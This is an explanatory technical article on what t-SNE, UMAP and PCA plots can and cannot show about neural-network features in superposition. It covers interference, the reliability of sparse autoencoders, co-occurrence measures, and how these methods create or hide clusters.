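# What t-SNE and UMAP plots show of neural features in superposition: the effects of feature frequency and correlation

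## Features in superposition and the two kinds of plot

t-SNE and UMAP are methods for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat scatter plot in which points that were neighbours in the original space stay close together. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use them, along with the older principal component analysis (PCA), to look at the long vectors of numbers that a network computes. The plots often show separate clusters of dots, and readers often take each cluster for one thing that the network has learned. Whether a cluster deserves that reading depends on how networks store what they learn, and on what each dot stands for.

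### Activations and features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the *activation*, for each input, such as a token (a word or part of a word) or a patch of an image. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, the activation between layers has 768 numbers, so each token is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

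A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents: "is in French", say, or "mentions a dog". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own *feature direction*, a vector of the same length as the activation, and that the network adds this vector to the activation when the feature is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation h as

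h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its value on the input at hand. The value is zero when the feature is absent. A French sentence about a dog gets the French direction plus the dog direction, plus the directions of whatever else is true of it.

This is an assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, and its central term, "feature", is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without committing to any, though they wrote with one in mind, which was roughly a property that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. Some properties also don't fit a single direction well. Shi and colleagues cite language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

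### Superposition and interference

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. If a network used only such directions, anyone who knew them could recover each feature's value exactly by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Every other feature would contribute zero to that sum.

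A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must let some directions overlap. Storing features in this way is *superposition*. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, add a condition to the definition: some decoder must be able to read the feature values back to within a stated error, since overlapping directions that nobody can disentangle store nothing of use. For directions of length one, the dot product comes to

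wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all the other features j.

The sum on the right is *interference*. Every other feature adds to the readout of feature i in proportion to its value and to the overlap between the two directions. An absent feature has value zero and adds nothing, which is why superposition can be worthwhile.

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, and is otherwise off. Feature 1 has the direction +1 and feature 2 has the direction −1, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. It is positive when only feature 1 is on and negative when only feature 2 is on. The readout fails only when both are on, because they cancel to zero, which is also the activation when both are off. This happens with probability p² and adds a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the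 expected squared error is 2p². A network that represented only feature 1 would have an expected squared error of p. If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, fifty times as much. Sharing gives the larger error when p is above ½.

Three features in a plane show more of what can go wrong. Let A, B and C have unit directions 120° apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. The readout here replaces negative results with zero, an operation called a ReLU that is common in neural networks.

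| Features on | Activation | Raw readouts of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers the right two, but at half strength. When all three are active, it recovers none, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features, because both have the same activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to represent colours, with A as red, B as green and C as blue. A dark red (only one third red) and a salmon (full red with two thirds each of green and blue) both have the activation (⅓, 0), so no plot of these activations could separate them. If at most two of the three features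 may be active at once, each activation has only one possible source, but this excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

In wide layers the overlaps can be far smaller. Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on the largest overlap. Among n unit vectors in m dimensions, some pair has a dot product with absolute value at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))). For three vectors in a plane this is ½, which the triangle attains. For 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions it is about 0.035. The bound describes the best possible arrangement, and a trained network may have much larger overlaps. Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between features that tend to be active together can help the readout, so training may place such features close together because this lowers the error.

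### Estimating features with sparse autoencoders

In these examples the directions are given. For a trained network nobody has the list, and the usual tool for estimating it is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small model trained on the network's activations. It first computes from the activation h a long list z of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

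z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c so that the rebuilt ĥ comes close to h, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column of D is its direction. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one of the best-known sparse autoencoders, which has 4,096 latents, on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Researchers label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it.

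A latent is an estimate of a feature, and it can be a poor one, because autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, not to find the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations built from features they had chosen themselves. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active thousands of times more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

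Which latents an autoencoder learns also depends partly on chance. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if the direction of some latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle.) On average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many latents recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. A plot of one autoencoder's latents therefore contains some dots that another seed would have put elsewhere, and if the result of the artificial test holds here too, many rare features have no dot at all.

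### How often features occur, alone and together

*Feature frequency* is the share of inputs on which a feature is active. In the GPT-2 autoencoders of Gerasimov and colleagues, latents that recur in nearly every run are active on 0.44% of tokens on average, while those that recur in almost no runs are active on 0.18%. Two independent features with a frequency of 0.44% would both be active on only about one token in 52,000, so any particular pair would rarely interfere. But these autoencoders use up to 64 latents for every token, so a readout can still pick up small contributions from dozens of other features at once.

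Real features are not independent either. Two features *co-occur* when both are active on the same input, and text about chemistry will bring whole groups of them along together. Measuring this takes some care, because two very common features will often coincide by luck. Take an invented sample of 1,000 passages and two features, "is about chemistry" and "contains a chemical formula":

| | Formula | No formula | Total |
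|---|---|---|---|
| About chemistry | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not about chemistry | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Jaccard similarity* divides the number of passages with both features by the number with at least one: 40 / (40 + 60 + 10) = 0.36. The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It multiplies the two counts on which the features agree, subtracts the product of the two on which they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

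φ = (40 × 890 − 60 × 10) / √(100 × 900 × 50 × 950) ≈ 0.54

Phi is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that are always active on the same passages. Its advantage over Jaccard similarity is clearest when features are common. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on 800 of the 1,000 passages and share 640, the number expected by chance. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.67, well above that of the chemistry pair, but their phi coefficient is exactly 0. Phi still depends partly on frequency, because it can reach 1 only if the two features are equally frequent. If all 50 passages with a formula had been about chemistry, phi in the table would still have been only 0.69.

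A co-occurrence score depends as much on the unit of counting as on the formula. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) computes both measures for the latents of a language model, and counts two latents as co-occurring if both are active anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. A latent for chemical symbols and a latent for units of measurement could score highly on that count without ever being active on the same token. The score therefore measures whether two latents belong to the same kind of document, whereas interference requires both to be active in the same activation.

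### What a dot stands for

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each take a set of vectors and give every vector a position in the plane. PCA projects the vectors onto the two perpendicular axes along which they vary most. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) moves the points around the plane until each has, as far as possible, the same neighbours as in the original space. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) has much the same aim and works from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. All three work the same way whatever the vectors are, and in work on neural networks the vectors may be of two quite different kinds.

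In an *activation plot*, each dot is the activation for one input. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) shows these plots layer by layer for two language models given the same problems in several languages. The dots cluster by language near the input and output, and the languages mix in the middle layers. In *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), each dot is a sentiment, addition or question-answering prompt, positioned by its average activation in the last layer. The three groups separate more cleanly in a larger GPT-2 model than in smaller ones. The paper treats the separation as a sign of "task-aware abstractions". It may be, but a sum differs from a film review in vocabulary and digits as well as in task, and any of these differences could separate the groups.

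In a *direction plot*, each dot is one feature direction, and no inputs are plotted. Usually the dots are latents. In an early example, Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to plot their 4,096 latents together with the 512 latents of a smaller autoencoder. Li and colleagues used t-SNE and drew more frequent latents as larger dots. Prieto and colleagues didn't need latents, because they trained a small network to store which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of text. Its features are the words themselves, and each dot is the column of the network's weights for one word.

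A cluster in an activation plot is a group of inputs with similar activations, whereas a cluster in a direction plot is a group of features with similar directions. Suppose an activation plot of encyclopaedia passages has a cluster in which nearly every passage is about chemistry. These passages might have similar activations because they share one strong feature, "is about chemistry", or because they share a dozen weaker ones for formulas, units, laboratory verbs and the dry style of reference works, none of which is about chemistry as such.

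A direction plot might have a cluster of chemistry latents. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) lists some candidates, including latents automatically labeled "Paper-related Chemistry" and "Iron and Silver Chemistry". The paper selected them by comparing their labels with the word "chemistry", so we don't know whether they lie near each other. If they did, the plot would show that the network gives these features overlapping directions, but not how many passages each is active on or whether those passages resemble one another in other ways.

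A cluster can appear in one plot without appearing in the other. A network with a single, strong chemistry feature could produce a large cluster of passages in the activation plot but only one dot in the direction plot. A network with fifty chemistry features in nearly the same direction, each active on one token in a million, would produce a tidy cluster in the direction plot. But an activation plot of ten thousand tokens would probably contain no tokens on which any of them was active. A more frequent feature affects more of the dots in an activation plot, but each feature has one dot in a direction plot, regardless of its frequency.

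The absence of clusters is just as ambiguous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, applies UMAP to latent directions and proposes that related latents scattered across the plot suggest stronger superposition. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines networks trained on the gene activity of single cells, and its UMAP plots of latent directions were also shapeless clouds. In that case, however, the scatter meant only that the directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0007. The latents did form groups that were active together, but the study had to draw a graph of co-occurrence to show them.

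de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, defend such plots as a source of hypotheses to test later. They give good examples, such as a plot of research abstracts that exposed clusters of retracted papers, but concede that a misleading visual impression is hard to dispel. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows that any t-SNE plot with well-separated clusters could have come from data with strongly separated clusters or from data with clusters whose separation is arbitrarily weak. A reader therefore needs evidence from outside the plot to infer that the vectors are clustered, and further evidence to infer that a cluster of vectors corresponds to a feature of the network.

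## How t-SNE and UMAP turn distances into clusters

Ten thousand activations have about 50 million pairwise distances, and no two-dimensional plot can reproduce them all. t-SNE and UMAP keep only information about which points are close together relative to the rest, so a reader can learn only a limited amount from the size, density and position of a cluster.

### Affinities and perplexity

t-SNE is the work of van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), who described it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It takes n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, which may be activations or feature directions, and gives each point i an *affinity* to every other point j:

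pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all points k other than i

The numerator is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on point i, close to one for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities of point i add up to one. The *bandwidth* σᵢ is the width of the curve.

Suppose a point has three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 1.2 and 4, and that 2σ² = 1. The numerators are e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻¹·² = 0.301 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.687, gives affinities of about 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03. The last neighbour is twice as far away as the nearest, but its affinity is a twentieth as large.

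Users don't set the bandwidths themselves. They choose one number for the whole plot, the *perplexity*, and the program searches for the bandwidth that gives each point that perplexity. The definition is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ|ᵢ log₂ pⱼ|ᵢ

In the example H is about 1.14 and the perplexity about 2.2. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. Three equal affinities would give exactly 3, and a single affinity of 1 would give 1. This point has two proper neighbours and a small fraction of a third. A wider bell always raises the perplexity, so the program can home in on the right width by trial:

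| 2σ² | Affinities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.44, 0.03 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.10 | 2.6 |
| Very large | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.0 |

Real plots need larger perplexities. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical and used 40 themselves. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, argue for a perplexity of roughly the number of points expected in a cluster, which is hard to apply when some features are thousands of times more frequent than others. If the perplexity is n − 1 or more, all affinities are equal, and Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that the best possible plot puts every point in the same spot.

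The search for bandwidths removes all information about absolute scale. If the three neighbours were ten times as far away, at squared distances of 100, 120 and 400, the search would return 2σ² = 100 and the same three affinities. Adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change the affinities either. Squared distances of 101, 101.2 and 104 still give 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03, because the extra factor e⁻¹⁰⁰ cancels, even though the three neighbours are now almost equally far away. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* builds its main proofs on this invariance to added constants.

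Every point therefore gets about the same number of neighbours, even one that lies far from everything else. When the points are directions of length one, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, so latents at nearly right angles to one another all have squared distances close to 2. With a perplexity of 30, t-SNE still gives each latent about thirty neighbours, which may be only slightly closer than the other latents.

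Affinities need not be mutual. Suppose that the neighbour at squared distance 4 is an outlier, with nothing else near it, and has an affinity of 0.9 to our point, against 0.03 in the other direction. t-SNE averages the two:

pᵢⱼ = (pⱼ|ᵢ + pᵢ|ⱼ) / 2n

With four points in all, this pair gets (0.03 + 0.9) / 8 ≈ 0.12. If the nearest neighbour's affinity to our point is 0.5, that pair gets 0.13, hardly more. Van der Maaten and Hinton added this step because an outlier would otherwise have tiny affinities to every other point and could end up almost anywhere in the plot. The step also ties the outlier to the group nearly as firmly as the group's members are tied to each other.

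### Attraction and repulsion in the plane

Each point also has a position yᵢ in the plane, and the positions have affinities of their own:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, summed over all pairs of different points k and l

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to solve what they call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A point in a ten-dimensional cloud can therefore have many moderately distant points around it for each close one, and the plane doesn't have room for them all at the right distance. The predecessor of t-SNE, which used a Gaussian in the plane as well as in the original space, placed these points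 too far out. Each pulled inwards only weakly, but together they pulled the plot towards its centre and closed the gaps between clusters.

The three-neighbour example shows how the slower-falling curve opens those gaps. The nearest neighbour's affinity is about 20 times that of the furthest. If the nearest is at distance 1 in the plane, and we ignore the averaging step and all other points, a Gaussian with the same width would reproduce this ratio with the furthest neighbour at distance 2, as in the data. With the Student t curve, it would have to be at distance 6.3, so a twofold difference in distance becomes about sixfold. Some of the white space in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the choice of curve.

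To find the positions, t-SNE minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The measure C penalizes separating neighbours much more heavily than placing distant points side by side. A pair with p = 0.10 and q = 0.01, which are close neighbours that the plot has pulled apart, adds 0.23 to C. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.10, which are distant points that the plot has put close together, contributes −0.02. This second mistake raises C only indirectly, because the q values must add up to one and a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

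The program starts from some arrangement and moves every point a little in the direction that lowers C, typically a thousand times. The slope for point i is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ)(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹

and the point moves against it. Two points approach each other if pᵢⱼ exceeds qᵢⱼ and separate if it is smaller. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, split the sum into an attraction, which contains pᵢⱼ, and a repulsion, which contains only the positions in the plane. Attraction acts almost exclusively between points that were neighbours in the data. Repulsion acts between all pairs, and the original distances play no part in it. Two clusters that share no neighbours will push each other apart in just the same way whether they lay next to each other in the original space or at opposite ends of it.

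### The random start and early exaggeration

In the original method, the points start at random positions very close to the origin. C has many local minima, so different starts lead to different plots. In an example from Linderman and Steinerberger, t-SNE with default settings tangled even a simple line of points in three dimensions. The random start had interlocked parts of the line, and no later step could separate them.

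*Early exaggeration* makes good arrangements easier to find. For the first part of the run, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, which strengthens attraction but not repulsion. Groups of neighbours contract into tight clumps, and the empty space between the clumps lets them move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for 50 steps. Van der Maaten's faster 2014 version uses a factor of 12 for 250 steps, now the usual setting.

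Cai and Ma (2022), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, worked out what these steps compute. As long as all the points are close to the origin, repulsion is weak and nearly uniform. If we leave it out, one step with exaggeration factor α and step size h is

yᵢ ← yᵢ − hα Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

so each point moves towards its neighbours, weighted by affinity. The sum is the i-th entry of Ly, where L is the *Laplacian* of the graph that links points by their affinities. If the graph falls into separate pieces, repeating the step brings all the points of a piece together in one place. *Spectral clustering*, an older method that finds groups in a graph from the eigenvectors of its Laplacian, relies on the same property. Cai and Ma prove that the two computations agree in the limit of many points. This explains how t-SNE can find clusters without knowing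 how many there are.

In the same analysis, each clump ends up at the average of its members' starting positions, so a random start gives a random layout of clumps. Cai and Ma find that after exaggeration ends, the clumps repel one another and the whole plot expands quickly, then small local adjustments continue for a long time. They conclude that such plots reliably show which points belong together, but not which clusters are neighbours.

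They advise running t-SNE several times, since an unlucky random start occasionally splits a cluster, and shortening the exaggeration phase if the data are only weakly clustered. For example, they suggest about (log n)² steps, which is 84 for 10,000 points, a third of the usual 250. For strongly clustered data, they suggest replacing the random start with two eigenvectors of the Laplacian.

### Reading size, density and gaps

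If two groups of 500 activations are far apart and identical except that one is ten times as spread out, the affinities within each group are the same, so t-SNE should draw them at about the same size. If the tight group instead has 2,000 points, each point still has about the same number of neighbours and the same total attraction, so the dots settle at roughly even spacing. The tight group then covers something like four times the area of the loose one.

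A large cluster in an activation plot mainly means that the researcher plotted many inputs of that kind. In a direction plot, it means that the autoencoder has many latents of that kind, and their number depends partly on the autoencoder's size. In both plots, a cluster's size is a poor guide to how varied its members are.

How tight the clusters look depends partly on the settings. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) scored plots on how well they preserve close neighbourhoods (L) and the overall layout (G), and varied the exaggeration factor, which strengthens attraction, from 1 (no exaggeration) to 32. Higher exaggeration made the clusters more compact, but L fell from 0.370 to 0.045, which means the plots lost most of the information about which points are neighbours. G stayed within 0.011, so the layout did not improve. A plot with compact clusters may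 therefore represent the data less faithfully than one with ragged clusters.

The gaps between clusters are the least informative part of the plot. Their width depends on the Student t curve, repulsion and the points' starting positions, and hardly at all on the original distance when two clusters share no neighbours. If clusters share neighbours, attraction between those points tends to keep the clusters close, so adjacency is weak evidence of similarity, and somewhat better evidence if it appears in several runs.

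Even a cluster that faithfully reflects the distances may not match the property a researcher is looking for. When van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 400 photographs of 40 people, some people were split into two clusters, usually because they faced a different way in some of the pictures. In a plot of 20 objects photographed from all sides, t-SNE placed four toy cars alongside one another, aligned by the direction they faced, without clearly separating them. Distance between pixels depends on pose as well as identity, just as distance between activations depends on every active feature.

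Some variants try to restore density, the best known being den-SNE and densMAP (2021), which adapt t-SNE and UMAP so that loose groups take up more room. *DR-SNE* (2026) tests such methods by ranking the points by density in the data and again in the plot, then comparing the two rankings. It estimates the density around each point from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. When *DMT-Dens* (2026) removed the density term from its method, the plot matched the data's density less closely but preserved neighbourhoods better. *ScaleMAP* (2026) changes UMAP's variables instead of adding a term, and largely avoids this trade-off on its benchmarks, preserving neighbourhoods about as well as UMAP.

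### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the computation is close to that of t-SNE. The program finds the k nearest neighbours of each point and links the point to them with weights

wᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance, ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the program chooses σᵢ so that the weights of point i add up to log₂ k. For the three neighbours of the earlier example, at distances 1, 1.10 and 2, the total must be log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. This gives σ ≈ 0.18 and weights of 1, 0.58 and 0.003.

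The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is, so UMAP links every point to at least one other at full weight. As with t-SNE, fitting σᵢ separately for each point discards the absolute scale of distances. McInnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface once distances are stretched or shrunk from place to place. If a link has weight a when computed from one of its points and b when computed from the other, UMAP combines them as a + b − ab.

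UMAP also arranges points by attraction and repulsion. It pulls each pair of linked points together, and with each pull it pushes one of the two away from a few points chosen at random. This sampling greatly reduces the computation needed. On 70,000 images of handwritten digits, UMAP took 87 seconds, and the fastest t-SNE program in the comparison took 292. UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout computed from the graph rather than from random positions.

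Two settings matter most:

- The *number of neighbours*, k, has a role similar to that of perplexity. Small values bring out fine detail and tend to break the plot into many pieces, while large values average the detail away in favour of the broad shape.
- The *minimum distance* controls how tightly dots may pack. McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic", so a reader should not take compact UMAP clusters as a sign of compact data.

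The choice of metric also affects both methods. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically for feature directions of length one, but they can disagree for activations. If one token has all the features of another at twice the strength, the two activations have a cosine similarity of 1 but may be far apart in Euclidean distance. Opposite directions are far apart under either metric. Two features that share a single dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1, therefore don't appear as neighbours in a direction plot, even though they overlap as much as two directions can. The plot can show features that overlap positively, but cannot show this kind of superposition.

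It is unclear whether UMAP plots are better than t-SNE plots. McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP "arguably" preserves more of the global structure. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* found that for every UMAP setting it tried, some perplexity gave a t-SNE plot that scored higher on both neighbourhoods and layout. *NCP* (2026), which needed a layout method for packing circles, tuned both methods on eight datasets. It found that t-SNE spread points more evenly and preserved neighbourhoods better on seven of the datasets, with an average score of 0.392 against UMAP's 0.351. These comparisons favour t-SNE, but results vary too much between datasets and settings to trust either method by default.

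### PCA

PCA projects the data onto the two axes of greatest variance, without using neighbours, bandwidths or a random start. Unlike the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot, these axes have a meaning, and readers can look up how much each of the original numbers contributes to them.

A projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a gap between two groups in a PCA plot is at least as wide in the original space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separate in that space. Li and Mossel placed ten clusters of 100 points around ten centres that were all the same distance apart. The variance between the centres is spread evenly over nine directions, so any two axes can show at most two ninths of it. The clusters overlapped in the PCA plot, but t-SNE separated them.

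High-variance directions also dominate PCA, whether or not they are interesting. If one of the 768 numbers in an activation ranges over hundreds while the others stay between −1 and 1, the first axis will mostly show that number. This can affect t-SNE plots too, because people often reduce the data with PCA first. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced all their data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, which removed anything that varied only along the discarded directions. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* found that keeping just five components gave t-SNE plots almost the same overall layout score as PCA itself, but lowered the neighbourhood score to 0.084. A caption that names only t-SNE may therefore omit a step that affected the plot more than the perplexity did.

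### When real clusters are sure to appear

Researchers have proved that t-SNE shows distinct clusters in the data under certain conditions. Arora and colleagues call a cluster fully visible if its points are at most half as far from one another in the plot as from any point outside it. Their theorem applies when the clusters in the data are roughly round, meaning that most distances within a cluster are close to a single value, and well separated, meaning that distances between clusters are somewhat larger. With suitable settings, every cluster is then fully visible at the end of early exaggeration with a probability of at least 99%.

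t-SNE can separate round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions when their centres are only about d^¼ apart, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, even though the radius of each cloud is about d^½. For two clouds in 768 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction and their centres half a radius apart, squared distances average 1,536 within a cloud and 1,728 between clouds. A point is only about 6% further from a typical member of the other cloud than from one of its own. t-SNE can still separate the clouds because distances in so many dimensions vary little around their averages, and the fitted bandwidths turn a small but consistent difference in distance into a large difference in affinity. Arora and colleagues plot ten such clouds with the same relative separation, and t-SNE separates them while PCA produces a uniform mass.

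Linderman and Steinerberger prove that, during exaggeration, the points of a single cluster contract exponentially into a small ball. The ball's final size depends on how much affinity those points have to points outside the cluster. The proof does not rule out two clusters landing on the same spot, but a random start makes this extremely unlikely. With their recommended settings, the plot never has more separate balls than the data has clusters.

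But these theorems hold only under demanding conditions. Linderman and Steinerberger require every pair in a cluster to have at least a tenth of the affinity it would have if affinity were shared equally within the cluster. With a perplexity of 30, most pairs in a cluster of 1,000 points will usually fall below that. The theorem of Arora and colleagues requires the number of clusters to be much smaller than the fifth root of the number of points, which for ten clusters means far more than 100,000 points. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) checked real datasets that are known to cluster well, and none met the conditions for roundness and separation. Li and Mossel add that the theorems describe the plot at the end of exaggeration, usually with much stronger exaggeration than the standard 12. In their experiments, the finished plot looked quite different from the plot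 at that stage.

In practice, t-SNE often succeeds well outside these conditions. Van der Maaten and Hinton classified handwritten digits by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.75% using the original 784 numbers per image and 5.13% using the two coordinates of a t-SNE plot. At least for these digits, the plot preserved the groups and slightly sharpened them. However, success on data with known groups doesn't establish that clusters in a plot are real when the groups are unknown. The theorems start from clusters in the data and prove that they appear in the plot, whereas a reader has to infer from the plot whether the data has clusters.

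## When a plot invents clusters or hides them

The affinities in t-SNE can't be used to work out how far apart separate clusters were in the original space, because adding one constant to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged, as in the three-neighbour example.

We can add the same constant C to every squared distance in any set of points by moving each point √(C/2) along a new dimension of its own. Any two points then differ in two of the new dimensions, so their squared distance grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. In real data, if every activation contains independent noise in hundreds of dimensions, the noise adds almost the same amount to every squared distance and has little effect on the t-SNE plot. This insensitivity to a constant shift is sometimes useful, but it also removes evidence of how strongly the data are clustered.

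### One plot from many datasets

The *silhouette score* is a common measure of how well separated clusters are. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score of 1 means perfect separation and a score near 0 means hardly any. Suppose that points are 1 apart within clusters and 2 apart between them:

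| Added to squared distances | Distance within | Distance between | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 |

All three datasets have the same affinities. From the same random start, t-SNE would draw the same plot for each.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove the general result. Take any dataset with a positive silhouette score, and choose any smaller positive score. Some other dataset has that score and exactly the same stationary plots at every perplexity. (A plot is stationary when attraction and repulsion balance at every point, so that no point moves any further.)

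They demonstrated this on measurements of 2,638 single cells, each described by 50 numbers. They computed the squared distance between every pair of cells, scaled these down so that the largest was a small number ε, added 1 to each, and constructed a set of points with the resulting squared distances. Every squared distance in this "impostor" dataset lies between 1 and 1 + ε, yet its t-SNE plot is hard to distinguish from the plot of the real cells. UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, but in different positions. Adding a constant to every distance leaves UMAP's weights unchanged, but adding one to every squared distance changes them, because UMAP computes the weights from unsquared distances.

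The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours in the same order as before. A hierarchical clustering of the impostor also finds the same groups. The groups in the t-SNE plot are therefore present in the data, but t-SNE drew them the same way as well-separated groups even though they are barely separated.

An exact impostor also needs many dimensions. After the shift, n points always take up n − 1 dimensions, so the impostor cells occupy 2,637 dimensions, while the real ones occupied 50. Ten thousand activations would need 9,999 dimensions, so activations of 768 numbers each cannot be an exact impostor of any dataset. Approximate impostors are easier to produce. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension rose, but the plot hardly changed. Reducing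 the data with PCA first breaks the exact invariance, but they still obtained similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

### When all distances are almost equal

Bergam and colleagues show that if t-SNE can produce a stationary plot from one dataset, it can produce the same plot from another with the same number of points, whose squared distances are all arbitrarily close to 1. In their demonstration, they perturbed 200 equidistant points while keeping every squared distance within 1% of its original value, and different perturbations gave very different plots.

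Li and Mossel seem to prove the opposite, that t-SNE should draw such data as a single dot. If all the distances are exactly equal, so are all the affinities. At most three separate points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so with four or more points, the plot's affinities are all equal only if every point is in the same place. This arrangement brings the cost C to zero. Li and Mossel extend the result to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are nearly equidistant, provided that every point has the same fixed bandwidth. As the dimension grows, the points in the lowest-cost plot all lie within a region whose size shrinks towards zero.

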